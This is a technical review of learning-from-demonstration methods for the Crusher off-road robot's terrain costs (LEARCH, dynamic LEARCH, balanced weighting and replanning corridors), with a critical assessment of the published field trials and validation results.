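The counts also have to account for the vehicle's width. A planner usually treats the robot as a point, so it first spreads the costs to allow for the ground that the rest of the vehicle will cover. Crusher's planner averaged the costs of all cells within a fixed radius. If that area contains nine cells, driving a distance of 1 through the middle one adds one ninth to the count of each. When a track is narrower than the vehicle, a driver who follows it also accepts the verges, and the planner includes their costs. If the algorithm counted only the cells under the centre line, it would attribute the driver's choice entirely to the track.

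Some planners use the highest cost in the area instead of the average, so that one rock under a wheel has its full effect. Only the highest-cost cell's count should then increase, because small changes to the other cells would not affect the path's cost. Which cell that is depends on the costs learned so far, and the objective is no longer convex, so different starting costs can lead to significantly different results.

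The learned costs are therefore specific to one planner. If engineers switch that planner from averaging to taking the maximum, the old costs may no longer reproduce the example paths, even though the terrain and the driver's preferences are unchanged. The example paths remain valid, so engineers can fix this by rerunning the learning with the new planner.

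## Learned costs for satellite and aerial maps, 2006 to 2008

Crusher's prior maps were the first part of its software to use costs learned from demonstrations. Learning from satellite or aerial maps is easier than learning from onboard perception because each cell's features stay the same throughout the drive and the demonstrator can see the whole site at once. The learning algorithm can therefore treat the route as a single plan made with full knowledge of the map, whereas a driver in a vehicle keeps revising the plan as new ground comes into view.

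### Drawing routes on the image

To prepare for a test, someone drew routes on satellite or aerial imagery of the site, each showing how Crusher should travel from a start to a goal. LEARCH then searched for costs under which Field D\* would choose similar routes, using balanced weighting and corridors around the drawn lines to allow for imprecise drawing. The team applied the resulting cost function to every cell of the site. Sites covered tens to hundreds of square kilometres, so most of the map lay far from any drawn route.

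(On an undated web page, Silver and Bagnell, in *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, give a different account, in which the example paths came from people driving by remote control. The group's papers describe drawn routes for the prior maps and remote-controlled driving for the onboard costs, so the page probably mixes up the two.)

Ratliff and colleagues point out that the same drawn routes could be used to learn costs for several maps. A site might have satellite images, elevation data and laser scans from an aircraft, and the team often wanted to compare maps made from different combinations of these to see how much each source helped. An engineer setting costs by hand had to work out a new cost function for every combination, but with LEARCH the team could rerun the learning on the same routes.

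The group first tested LEARCH under ideal conditions, where a correct answer existed. They chose an arbitrary cost function, used the planner to generate routes from it, and gave LEARCH only the routes. With more routes, LEARCH learned costs that performed better on a separate set of routes generated by the same function. The gains shrank as the number of routes grew, because later routes partly repeated information from earlier ones. Performance also improved with more examples when people drew the routes.

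The team drew new routes for each test site. The results below therefore show how well a learned function works on other parts of the same site, but not whether it would work at another site with different vegetation or light.

### How closely the maps matched people's routes

The learned maps were an alternative to the team's engineered maps, which assigned a hand-set cost to each terrain class. The team had made an engineered map to support Crusher's operations at a test site of about 60 square kilometres. LEARCH produced a second map of the site from satellite imagery with a resolution of 60 centimetres.

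For the comparison, a member of the Crusher team who was not directly involved in overhead costing supplied a set of validation paths. The planner then found its own path between the same end points on each map. For a planned path *P*, the validation loss was:

*L*(*P*) = average over the cells *x* of *P* of [ 1 − exp(−*d*(*x*)²/*σ*²) ]

Here *d*(*x*) is the distance from cell *x* to the nearest point of the person's path, and *σ* sets the scale. A cell on the person's path contributes 0, a cell at distance *σ* contributes 0.63, and a cell at twice that distance contributes 0.98. If the planned path follows the person's for 60 per cent of its length and runs 2*σ* away from it for the rest, its loss is 0.39. (The papers print the formula without the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the loss negative.)

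Ratliff and colleagues report an average loss of 0.675 for the engineered map and 0.551 for the learned one, which is 18 per cent lower. Silver and colleagues later gave the reduction in this comparison as 23 per cent. They seem to have divided the difference by the learned map's loss instead of the engineered map's.

Either way, the learned map matched the validation paths better. But a loss of 0.551 is still high, because it means the planner's route was often far from the one the person had drawn. Some of that distance may be harmless, since two people will rarely draw the same route across several kilometres of open country. The group did not report how much two people's routes typically differ, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss a better map could have removed.

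The test also suited the learned map, because LEARCH had adjusted its costs to reproduce drawn routes, while the engineers, according to Sofman, had chosen theirs to imitate the onboard system's behaviour. An engineered map could predict a colleague's route less accurately and still guide the vehicle safely. Testing on a different person's paths guards against the learned map merely copying one person's habits, but it doesn't remove the difference in purpose between the two maps.

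### The timed comparison

Silver and colleagues estimate that preparing an engineered map for a Crusher test took one to two days of classification and tuning, while drawing example paths took one to two hours. Neither estimate includes turning raw imagery into feature maps, which both methods needed. Ratliff and colleagues estimate that the engineered method took several days per site, including validation and the extra maps for comparing data sources.

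The group also timed the two methods on a site of 2 square kilometres. An expert spent 40 minutes on the classification and another 20 tuning the cost of each class. Drawing example paths took 12 minutes. In a third trial, LEARCH learned from the same paths but used only the five-dimensional classification results as input.

| Inputs to the cost function | How the costs were set | Human time | Validation loss |
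|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classes | By hand | 40 + 20 = 60 min | 0.56 |
| Terrain classes | Learned from drawn paths | 40 + 12 = 52 min | 0.52 |
| All features | Learned from drawn paths | 12 min | 0.43 |

The first two rows use the same classification, so they differ only in how the classes got their costs. Setting five costs by hand is a very easy tuning problem, but LEARCH still did slightly better with 12 minutes of drawing than the expert did with 20 minutes of tuning. The last two rows use the same drawn paths and learning method, so the further drop from 0.52 to 0.43 must come from the inputs. Of the total improvement of 0.13, about 0.04 came from learning the class costs and 0.09 from not using classes.

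Classification can have this effect even if every label is correct. Suppose one class is bushes. All bush cells then have the same cost, whether the plants are sparse or dense, so the planner will tend to cross a belt of bushes at its narrowest point. A person looking at the image might draw the route through a sparser patch a little farther along. If that patch has a different colour or texture, a function with access to all the features can learn to give it a lower cost. A function that receives only the class label must give cells in both patches the same cost, so no choice of cost for bushes will make the planner prefer the sparser patch.

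The extra features improved the score on paths held out of training, so they evidently carried information that mattered for choosing routes and was missing from the classes. This improvement wasn't guaranteed, because adding inputs makes overfitting more likely, especially with only 12 minutes' worth of drawing to train on.

The timed trial can't establish how much classification loses in general, because it covered one small site with one set of labels, and a finer set of classes might have kept more of the useful detail. Twenty minutes is a short time for tuning compared with the days the team normally spent on a site, so 0.56 is probably not the best an engineer could have achieved. The engineered map of the 60-square-kilometre site is the better test of the engineered method in normal use, and it also performed worse than the learned map. The timed trial is more informative about labour,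 since most of the expert's hour went into labelling and the learned map that used all the features didn't need any labels.

### Two courses driven with different maps

Matching people's drawings is only an indirect measure of good driving, so the team also compared the maps on the vehicle. They ran two experiments several months apart, each on one course at a different test site. Crusher drove each course once with the learned prior map and once with the engineered one, with nothing else deliberately changed. It also drove the second course once without a prior map.

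The team scored each run by the total cost that Crusher's onboard perception system assigned to the ground the robot drove over. In the table, the cost per metre is this total divided by the distance.

| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Cost per metre | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 1.68 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 2.22 | 264.5 |
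| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 2.99 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 3.65 | 517.9 |
| 2, none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 4.31 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2 to 3 per cent farther on each course, but the total cost was 23 per cent lower on the first and 15 per cent lower on the second. Every run used the same onboard perception and perception costs, which determined how Crusher handled nearby obstacles. The prior map influenced which obstacles it met by steering it towards one area or another long before the sensors could detect what was there.

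On the second course, dividing distance by speed gives a travel time of about 63 minutes without a prior map and 43 minutes with either the learned or the engineered map. Having a prior map therefore saved about 20 minutes, and using the learned map instead of the engineered one saved a few seconds. On the first course, the learned map saved nearly three minutes out of 45. UPI aimed at both safety and speed, and the learned map's advantage in these runs was mainly in safety, if the onboard costs are a fair measure of it.

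The maximum costs differ widely, but each comes from a single spot. On the second course, the engineered map lowered the total cost, but the maximum was more than twice as high as with no map, which one bad patch of ground could explain.

### How far to trust the field results

Crusher drove each course only once with each map. A vehicle that repeats a course with the same map won't take exactly the same route, because a slightly different view of one bush can send it around the other side. Without repeat runs, nobody can tell how much of the difference between two maps is due to this ordinary variation. The papers also don't give the order of the runs, which could matter because a six-tonne vehicle flattens vegetation along its route.

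Silver and colleagues had few runs, so they counted each stretch between two waypoints as an independent trial. Taking both courses together, they found the reduction in average cost significant at the 5 per cent level and the increase in average speed at the 10 per cent level. If the choice of map made no difference to speed, a result as strong as theirs would still turn up as often as one time in ten. All the stretches in a run also shared the same weather, light and vehicle condition, so treating them as fully independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The evidence is reasonable for lower cost but weak for higher speed.

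The onboard cost function that supplied the scores was engineered by hand, so the experiment judged a learned function by the kind of function it was meant to replace. Silver and colleagues defend the choice on the grounds that the onboard function had given a high level of autonomous performance in many earlier experiments. That function also used much finer data than any overhead map. The choice probably didn't favour the learned map, since the losing map was supposed to imitate the onboard system.

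A less obvious problem is that drawn routes determine only the ratios between the learned map's costs, not how those costs should compare with the onboard costs that Crusher merged with them. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a unit of cost may not have meant the same thing in the two functions, so they compared average costs as well as totals. But a mismatch would also affect the driving. If the prior map's costs were too low, Crusher would underestimate the cost of distant ground and readily make long detours to avoid slightly costly ground nearby. It would then drive farther and accumulate less onboard cost, which is the pattern in the table. Some of the learned map's advantage could therefore have come from its scale rather than from a better ranking of the terrain. The papers report no run that would separate the two effects, such as one with the engineered map's costs reduced by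 a constant factor.

### From trial to standard practice

In 2005 and 2006, Crusher's prior maps mostly came from the engineered method. An early version of the learned method ran in smaller field tests during 2006. In 2007 and 2008, LEARCH became the default way of making prior maps.

The published distances driven with learned maps vary, probably because the driving continued while the group was writing about it, judging by the dates. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, give more than 150 kilometres in the abstract in the conference proceedings, but more than 300 in Carnegie Mellon's copy of the abstract. In 2009, Ratliff and colleagues reported more than 600 kilometres of autonomous driving monitored by the sponsor, plus hundreds of kilometres of other field tests, and the 2010 paper repeats these figures.

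The field tests took place at many locations across the continental United States, on courses of up to 20 kilometres. They are good evidence that the method was practical, because the team had to make a usable map of one unfamiliar site after another and kept choosing to do so by drawing routes. But most of this driving was not repeated with an engineered map for comparison, and the papers don't break down the failures by cause, so the distance driven doesn't show that the learned maps were better than engineered ones. The evidence for that comes from the offline scores and about 25 kilometres of paired runs.

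## Learning from a drive when the terrain is only partly seen, 2009

During the trials of learned prior maps, Crusher still computed its onboard costs with a function that engineers had written and tuned by hand. To replace it, the group had to learn from drives in which most of the route was out of sight at any moment. In *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009) extended LEARCH to this case and called the result dynamic LEARCH.

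Crusher's six laser scanners and four sets of cameras supplied detailed features only out to 20 metres. Since waypoints were 200 metres to 2 kilometres apart, the sensors covered 1 to 10 per cent of the way to the next one. The features also changed during the drive. A bush that returns a handful of laser points at 18 metres may return a dense cloud at 5, and its outline changes as the vehicle moves around it. Silver and colleagues add that objects move, light and weather change, and the sensors are noisy.

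### A first attempt with ten-metre maps

The group had tried a simpler version in 2006, in the paper that introduced MMPBoost. Ratliff and colleagues used logs of an experienced operator steering a large robot by remote control through several kilometres of difficult terrain. They took 301 examples from these logs, each pairing a feature map of the ground within 10 metres of the robot with the route the robot then took to the edge of that map. They assumed that the operator had intended this route from the start.

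The goal usually lay far outside such a small map, so the group used costs from overhead imagery to compute the lowest-cost path to the goal from each of several points on the map's edge. The planner added the cost of that path to the cost of reaching the edge point and chose the route with the lowest total. Without the outside costs, the learned costs would have had to account for every turn using only the terrain inside the circle, even when the operator turned left only because the goal was on the left.

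The operator could also see much farther than 10 metres. Someone who notices a parked vehicle 50 metres away will steer around it early, and the log will contain a turn with no apparent cause. The operator tried to avoid this by waiting until the robot was about 10 metres from any obstacle missing from the overhead data before reacting to it.

After a few rounds of boosting, the learned costs reproduced the operator's routes better than engineered costs that had taken weeks of field testing to tune. On one narrow path through trees, the planner using the engineered costs took a shortcut into dense woods, while the planner using the learned costs stayed on the path, as the operator had. But the comparison apparently used the same 301 examples that MMPBoost had learned from, so it mainly shows that the method could fit data of this kind.

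### One drive as many planning problems

Dynamic LEARCH, which has no fixed 10-metre limit, cuts a drive into time steps and treats each one as a separate planning problem. The problem is to find a route from the robot's position at that moment to the goal, using only the data available by then. The example path for each step is the rest of the drive. A drive with 500 time steps therefore provides 500 example paths, each slightly shorter than the one before and each with its own feature map.

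At every step, each cell in the map is either visible or unseen. A cell is visible if it lies within sensor range and the sensors have observed it, so nearby ground hidden behind a bank is unseen. The cost function being learned sets the costs of visible cells, and a separate rule that stays fixed during training sets the costs of unseen cells. A robot that travels long distances needs such a rule anyway. It can be a prior map, an extrapolation from ground the robot has recently crossed, or a single constant for all unknown terrain.

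Let *f*ₜ(*x*) be the features of cell *x* at time step *t*, and *Eₜ* the rest of the drive from that step onward. *C* is the cost function being learned and *U*(*x*) the fixed cost of an unseen cell. The total cost of a path *P* at step *t* is then

*Kₜ*(*P*) = (sum of *C*(*f*ₜ(*x*)) over the visible cells of *P*) + (sum of *U*(*x*) over the unseen cells of *P*)

and, apart from the term that favours simple cost functions, the objective is

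*O*[*C*] = sum over *t* of { *Kₜ*(*Eₜ*) − min over *P* of [ *Kₜ*(*P*) − *Lₜ*(*P*) ] }

The loss *Lₜ*(*P*) measures how far *P* departs from the example path, counting only visible cells. For each time step, the expression in braces is the same gap as in ordinary LEARCH. The features have a time index but *C* doesn't, so a single cost function has to reproduce the driver's choices throughout the drive. If a bush is in view for ten steps before the driver passes it, and its sensor readings differ each time, its cost has to be high enough in all ten maps to keep the planned path out of it.

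In each round, the algorithm builds a cost map for every time step, runs the planner on it, and compares the visitation counts of the planned and example paths. It counts only visits to visible cells, because changing *C* doesn't affect the cost of unseen cells. Suppose that at one step the example path crosses 20 cells of visible grass and 300 unseen cells, while the planned path crosses 12 of visible grass, 6 of visible bush and 280 unseen cells. The regression then uses differences of −8 for grass and +6 for bush. If the two paths coincide within sensor range, the step contributes no correction, even if they pass on opposite sides of a hill 500 metres away.

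### How unseen ground affects the learned costs

The costs of unseen cells still influence what the algorithm learns, because they help determine which path the planner returns. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away and there are bushes just ahead of the vehicle. The driver goes around them, which takes 24 metres of visible grass and brings the vehicle to the edge of sensor range at a point 90 metres from the goal. Driving through the bushes would take 14 metres of grass and 6 of bush, and would reach the edge at a point only 80 metres from the goal. Let grass cost 1 per metre, bush *b* and unseen ground *u*. Ignoring the margin, the planner takes the driver's route only if

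24 + 90*u* < 14 + 6*b* + 80*u*

The cost of bush has to be above 3.3 if *u* is 1 and above 8.3 if *u* is 4, even though the drive and the sensor data are the same. The driver's route includes 10 more metres of unseen ground, so the higher the cost of that ground, the higher the cost of bush must be for the route to be worthwhile.

Silver and colleagues compare this to the role of the planner. LEARCH finds costs that reproduce the driving with one particular planner and one particular rule for unseen ground. If a team trained with a detailed prior map and then ran the vehicle with a constant cost for unseen ground, the onboard costs might no longer produce the driver's behaviour.

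Prior and onboard costs may differ in scale, a problem that drawn routes left unsolved. The fixed costs of unseen cells also help with this. In dynamic LEARCH, multiplying the costs of visible cells by ten would change many planned paths, because the costs of unseen cells would stay the same. The demonstrations therefore tie the onboard costs to the scale of the unseen ones. This should reduce the mismatch in Crusher's merged map, provided the vehicle later uses the same unseen costs as in training.

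A driver may know things about distant ground that the robot doesn't, or interpret the same map differently. Suppose the driver later makes a wide detour around a hill for reasons that the robot's map doesn't show. The detour lies in unseen cells, so it doesn't enter the visitation counts, but it raises the cost of the example path and makes the learned costs seem to fit that time step poorly. Silver and colleagues therefore had the planner choose the unseen part of the example path again in every round, while the visible part stayed close to the actual drive. This doesn't help if the driver turns within sensor range only because of something farther off, such as a bridge missing from the map. The algorithm will then attribute the turn to the nearby terrain.

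### What the driver did and what the driver intended

Ideally, the learning algorithm would compare the planner's route at each time step with the route the driver intended at that moment. But the log contains only the route the driver eventually took, which can differ from the intended one because drivers change their plans as they see more terrain.

Silver and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cul-de-sac. At one time step, the ground ahead looks open, and the driver probably intends to go straight. At the next, the sensors detect obstacles that block the way, and the driver turns aside. From the second step onward, the log is a good example of how to respond to those obstacles. But the example path for the first step includes the same turn, so on that step's map the driver seems to turn away from open ground for no reason.

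Suppose the driver had to go through bushes to get around the dead end. At the first step, the planned path crosses 20 visible cells of open grass, while the example path crosses 8 of grass and 12 of bush. The planned path's visitation count is 12 higher for grass and 12 lower for bush, so the algorithm raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of bush. Both changes are wrong, because the driver preferred grass and entered the bushes only after finding that the grass led to a dead end.

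Counting only visible cells reduces this problem. While the turn is more than 20 metres ahead, the visible part of the example path goes straight on, as the driver intended. The misleading steps are those where the turn is already visible but the reason for it is not. A deep dead end causes more trouble, because the driver has to come back out over ground that was visible during the approach.

Silver and colleagues considered it far too tedious and expensive to record what the driver actually planned at every instant, so they used the rest of the drive to approximate the plan. They removed the time steps that fitted the others unusually badly.

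### Three kilometres of driving

Crusher's safety operators provided the training data by driving the vehicle remotely through sets of waypoints. Three operators took part over several months, in varying places and weather. The final training set covered about 3 kilometres. Silver and colleagues described it in their 2009 paper as less than an hour of driving, but their 2010 paper gives a few hours of human time, which may include work other than driving.

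According to the 2010 paper, so little driving was enough because it gave hundreds of thousands of examples of cells to cross and millions more of cells to avoid. The data are less varied than these numbers suggest. Crusher's perception software used cells 20 centimetres wide, so a line 3 kilometres long crosses only about 15,000 of them. Most of the examples must therefore be the same ground at different time steps, or neighbouring cells under the vehicle's body. Repeated views help the cost function cope with changing features, but they don't add new kinds of terrain. According to the 2009 paper, when tests in a new environment show that the training set is insufficient, a few more minutes of demonstration are enough to adapt to that environment.

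The team recorded raw camera and laser data during the drives and later replayed it through Crusher's perception software to compute the features available at each time step. These included the height of objects and the density of material at wheel height, at hull height and above the vehicle. If someone added or changed a feature, the team could replay the old data and learn a new cost function without more driving.

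The team used the demonstrations only for the perception module that covered the first 20 metres. A second module supplied coarser data out to 60 metres. It got its costs by near-to-far learning, so it adapted automatically to whatever cost function the first module used.

The group used linear regressions with a few small decision trees as learned features so that the robot could compute costs quickly onboard. The first few trees lowered the validation loss, but adding more eventually caused overfitting.

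### Training with the vehicle's own planner

For the prior maps, the group had trained with Field D\* alone. The onboard costs also had to suit Crusher's local planner, which chose only from manoeuvres the vehicle could perform. Silver and colleagues explain that costs learned with an unconstrained planner are generally too low for a constrained one.

Suppose Field D\* can avoid a rock with a slight bend that adds 1 metre of grass to the route, while the local planner's gentlest manoeuvre around it adds 6 metres. If grass costs 1 per metre, Field D\* will go around the rock once crossing it adds more than 1 to the route's cost, but the local planner will keep driving over it until the added cost exceeds 6. Learning with Field D\* can stop well before the added cost reaches 6, because the paths Field D\* plans already match the driver's. Crusher later drove too aggressively in field trials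 with costs learned this way.

The local planner also replanned so often that Crusher rarely completed a manoeuvre. A smooth swerve around a tree might consist of the beginnings of a dozen different manoeuvres. Silver and colleagues argue that training should compare the driver's swerve with the output of a single planning cycle, rather than with the combined path the robot actually follows, because the planner chooses one manoeuvre at a time. To start the swerve, it has to choose a hard turn over going straight on, even if later choices will shorten the turn, so the cost of the tree must be high enough relative to the cost of the ground covered by the whole hard turn.

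But the planner considered relatively few manoeuvres in a single cycle, and a person's path seldom matched any of them exactly. When none matched, some difference in visitation counts remained whatever the costs were, and the algorithm added noise to the cost function by trying to remove it.

An operator could have selected the best available manoeuvre for every planning cycle, but this would have been extremely tedious. The group used an automatic approximation instead, which the 2010 paper credits to Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain*. It replaces the driver's path with a plan that the local planner can choose:

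1. Learn a first cost function from the drives using Field D\*, which can follow a human path more closely.
2. At each time step, use this function to compute the average cost of every plan open to the local planner, and add a small penalty for length.
3. Take the plan with the lowest score as the new example path.
4. Learn the final cost function from these new examples, using the local planner.

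The method uses average cost because the first cost function is too low for the local planner, so minimising total cost could lead the robot to drive over an obstacle. In a made-up example, grass has a cost of 1 per metre, rock has a cost of 3, and the penalty is 0.001 per metre.

| Plan | Total cost | Average cost | Average plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on: 58 m of grass, 2 m of rock | **64** | 1.067 | 1.127 |
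| Swerve: 66 m of grass | 66 | **1.000** | **1.066** |
| Wide loop: 120 m of grass | 120 | **1.000** | 1.120 |

The plan with the lowest total cost goes over the rock. The swerve and the loop have the same average cost because both stay on grass, but the swerve is shorter, so it has a smaller length penalty and wins. If the penalty's weight were 0.02 per metre, the straight plan would win again. Silver and colleagues note that a program can choose the weight by testing different values on validation data, so nobody has to tune it by hand.

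The local planner can reproduce the new example path, which removes a source of noise, but the driver's influence becomes less direct. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the score depends on the plan's length and on how good the ground is according to the first cost function, but not on the plan's distance from the driver's route. If the first function assigns too low a cost to some kind of bad ground, the new examples may cross it even where the driver went around, and the final cost function will learn from those examples.

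## Noisy, mistaken and inconsistent demonstrations: the remedies of 2008 to 2010

LEARCH works best when some permitted cost function would make the robot's planner reproduce the example paths, or come very close. People's routes often make this impossible because they are longer than necessary, stray from the best line, contradict one another and sometimes contain mistakes. In his thesis, Silver treats noisy and imperfect demonstration as inevitable. Silver and colleagues first addressed the problem in 2008, for routes drawn on overhead images, and extended their remedies to recorded drives in 2009.

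Bad demonstrations make the learned costs worse, including on new terrain. Silver and colleagues compare this to the effect of wrong labels on a classifier. The learning doesn't fail outright, because slack variables let the algorithm leave some constraints unmet.

### What goes wrong in a demonstration

Ratliff and colleagues observe that people often produce routes a few per cent longer than necessary. A driver may swing wide of an obstacle, turn more gently than the vehicle requires, or pass a large obstacle on the left when the right-hand side is slightly shorter. If the ground is the same on both sides, no cost function can make the planner go left, because changing the cost of that ground changes the cost of both routes by the same proportion. Silver and colleagues call such a route an unachievable example, meaning that no permitted cost function would make the planner reproduce it.

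Whether an example is achievable depends on the features and the planner as well as the driver. Suppose a driver always keeps 3 metres away from rocks on open grass. If a cell's features describe only that cell, the grass right beside a rock has the same features as the grass 3 metres away, so the planner will pass as close to the rock as its allowance for the vehicle's width permits. Adding blurred copies of the features would give grass near a rock different feature values from grass farther away, and the algorithm could learn a higher cost for it. The planner could then copy the driver's habit, as long as the driver was consistent.

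Small errors in steering or drawing are a separate problem. A path a cell or two to one side would often have been a slightly better example. These errors matter most in tight spaces. If a driver passes closer to a tree than the planner's allowance for the vehicle's width permits, the visitation counts will include the tree, and the algorithm will lower the tree's cost.

Drivers also differ in what they consider good driving, and one driver's standards may change from day to day. Even if each route is sensible, there may be no cost function that makes all of them optimal. Sometimes experts are "flat out wrong", as Silver and colleagues put it, and demonstrate driving that nobody would want the robot to copy.

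Other contradictions arise because the driver has information that the robot lacks. The driver may know the site from earlier visits, or may recognise a ditch in the camera image that the terrain features do not capture. The recorded drive can also differ from what the driver intended earlier, as in the cul-de-sac case.

Silver and colleagues decided against having an expert go through the demonstrations and remove the bad ones, for two reasons. It would take up some of the human time that learning from demonstration was supposed to save, and it assumes that experts can recognise every error. They can probably spot the worst ones, but someone who can't avoid small errors while driving may be no better at finding them afterwards.

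Automatically removing every imperfect example would not work either. So many human routes are imperfect that the team would lose much of its data and have to collect more. Many of the discarded routes would also contain something useful. A driver who takes a corner too wide in a meadow may show, a hundred metres later, how much bush is worth avoiding. The team therefore looked for ways to keep imperfect examples and limit the damage they do.

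### Balanced weighting for routes that are too long

Suppose all the ground is grass with identical readings, and the example path crosses 12 cells while the planned path crosses 10. The visitation count for grass differs by −2, so LEARCH lowers the cost of grass. This reduces the cost of both paths by the same proportion, so the planner still chooses the shorter one and the difference is the same in the next round. With a step size of 0.1, the cost of grass drops to 90 per cent of its original value after one round and to 14 per cent after 20. The two paths would cost the same only if the cost of grass were zero, and LEARCH's costs can approach zero but never reach it.

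The damage appears when the map contains other terrain. If a corner taken too wide in a demonstration keeps lowering the cost of grass while the cost of road stays the same, the robot will start leaving roads to cut across meadows. Silver and colleagues illustrate this with three example paths, one of which takes a needlessly long route across grass. That path kept the cost of grass so low that the planner could not match another example it could otherwise have reproduced.

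Balanced weighting removes the downward push by comparing proportions of terrain instead of numbers of cells. The algorithm divides the planned paths' visitation counts by their total, does the same for the example paths, and then subtracts one set of proportions from the other. In the all-grass case, grass makes up 10/10 of the planned path and 12/12 of the example path, so the difference is zero and the cost of grass stays the same.

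When the paths cross different terrain, balancing preserves the useful part of the correction. In this made-up case, the driver avoids some bushes that the planner would go through:

| | Grass | Bush | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path (cells) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Example path (cells) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ordinary difference | −7 | +4 | −3 |
| Planned path (share) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Example path (share) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
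| Balanced difference | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 |

Both versions lower the cost of grass and raise the cost of bush. But the ordinary differences always add up to the planned length minus the example length, so an example longer than the planned route produces a net push towards lower costs. The balanced differences always add up to zero. This matters when the regression can't fully separate the two kinds of ground, for instance because tall grass and thin bushes give similar readings. Ordinary weighting then lowers the cost of the ambiguous ground, because the 7 outweighs the 4, while balanced weighting gives the two sides equal weight.

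With many example paths, the algorithm pools the counts before dividing, so a single wasteful route can still have some influence, but the excess length of people's routes no longer pushes costs down overall. In the three-path illustration, balancing raised the cost of grass by about 12 per cent, and the planner then matched the example it had missed.

A correction altered in this way might no longer bring the planner closer to the driver. Ratliff and colleagues studied a version that divides each set of counts by the square root of the sum of their squares, instead of by their total. They proved that a small change of costs in this balanced direction still narrows the gap between the cost of the example path and that of the planned path, unless the two sets of counts are exactly proportional. In that case, which includes the all-grass example, the correction is meant to be zero.

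Silver and colleagues state the same result for division by totals, but it can fail, and their proof relies on a relation that holds only when the counts are proportional. Suppose the planned path crosses 8 cells of grass and 2 of bush, and the example path crosses 12 of grass and 4 of bush. The shares are 0.80 and 0.20 for the planned path and 0.75 and 0.25 for the example, so the balanced correction raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of bush, each in proportion to the difference of 0.05. The example path has 4 more cells of grass and 2 more of bush, so the gap widens in proportion to 4 × 0.05 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The error probably had little practical effect, since Ratliff and colleagues report that the two versions gave similar results.

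The group first tested balancing on artificial routes, which the planner had generated from a known cost function. Balancing made little difference there, which is consistent with the explanation, because routes generated this way are always achievable and never too long. Balanced weighting did clearly better than unbalanced weighting on routes that people had drawn on overhead maps.

This comparison used the cost ratio, which is the cost of a held-out example path divided by the cost of the planned path between the same points. Silver and colleagues chose the ratio because the difference in cost gets smaller whenever all the costs shrink, even if no route improves. Unbalanced learning from wasteful routes tends to shrink costs, so the difference could have improved because of the fault the test was meant to detect. Ratliff and colleagues also found a lower validation loss with balancing,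 using training sets of up to about 40 drawn paths.

The third test used drives by Crusher's three operators, and balancing again gave a lower validation loss. These tests are good evidence that balancing helps with human routes, whether drawn or driven. They are weaker evidence that length was the only reason, because human routes differ from artificial ones in many other ways.

Balancing has a theoretical drawback, since the corrections no longer follow the gradient of the stated objective. Learning can stop while the example path still costs more than the planned one. This is intended when the example is unachievable, because closing the gap would mean assigning the terrain zero cost.

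### Corridors for small errors

Balancing corrects a bias that builds up over whole routes. It doesn't help when an example path brushes against a tree, because the tree does make up a larger share of the example path than of the planned one. To handle errors of this size, the group stopped treating the example as the best path and assumed only that the best path lies close to it.

In practice, the algorithm draws a corridor around the example path *E*. The corridor contains every cell within a distance *β* of some cell on the path. In each round, the planner runs twice. One run finds the lowest-cost path on the map with the loss subtracted, as before. The other finds the lowest-cost path that stays inside the corridor, and this replanned example replaces the original in the visitation counts. Apart from the term that favours simple cost functions, the objective becomes

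*O*[*C*] = min over *P* inside the corridor of [ total cost of *P* ] − min over all *P* of [ (total cost of *P*) − *L*(*P*) ]

The loss *L*(*P*) still measures distance from the path the person actually drew or drove.

If the driver passed one cell too close to a tree, the planner can move the example away from it, so that the example's counts no longer include the tree. The example then no longer causes the algorithm to lower the cost of trees. Silver and colleagues show a case in which two example paths ran slightly too close to some trees. Without replanning, the cost of the trees could not rise far enough for the planner to match one of those examples. With replanning, the cost of the trees was on average three times as high.

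A corridor also straightens small detours, which removes some of the excess length that balancing is meant to handle. It can't correct a large detour, such as passing on the wrong side of a pond, because the shorter route lies outside the corridor.

For recorded drives, the corridor applies only to the visible cells, since dynamic LEARCH already lets the planner choose the unseen part of the example path. Silver and colleagues note that replanning the unseen part helps even when the corridor has zero width and the visible part of the path is therefore fixed.

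#### The loss of convexity

The objective is no longer convex, because the example now depends on the costs that the algorithm is trying to learn. Suppose a driver goes around a small bush over 10 cells of grass, while the direct line crosses 6 cells of grass and 2 of bush, and the corridor is wide enough to contain both paths. LEARCH starts with a cost of 1 for every cell, so the direct line costs 8 and the driver's path costs 10. The planner's path and the replanned example both follow the direct line, so their cell counts are identical and the algorithm makes no correction. Bush keeps the same cost as grass, although the driver went out of the way to avoid it.

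If bush had started at 3, the direct line would have cost 12. The replanned example would then have followed the driver's route, and so would the planner, leaving the margin aside. Whether the algorithm learns the driver's preference therefore depends on the starting costs.

A second example can free the algorithm from this trap. Suppose the same driver also goes around a large thicket, where the direct line lies well outside the corridor. The replanned example must also go around, so its counts differ from the planned path's and the cost of bush rises. Once that cost passes 2, the direct line in the first example costs more than 10, and the replanned example there switches to the side of the bush that the driver took. In practice, Silver and colleagues acknowledge that individual examples can lead to poor solutions but found that the effect disappeared with multiple examples. Ratliff and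 colleagues were satisfied with all the solutions they reached from more than a few examples. These are observations on the group's own data, and neither paper offers a guarantee.

#### How wide the corridor should be

As the small bush shows, a wide corridor can also let replanning remove a detour that the driver made on purpose. The group therefore measured the validation loss for different widths, up to 15 cells on overhead maps and up to 180 centimetres for recorded drives. In both tests, a narrow corridor gave a lower loss than none, but the loss rose again as the corridor widened. Silver and colleagues attribute the rise to over-smoothing, in which replanning starts to erase important information from the examples. A program can choose the width by testing on held-out paths.

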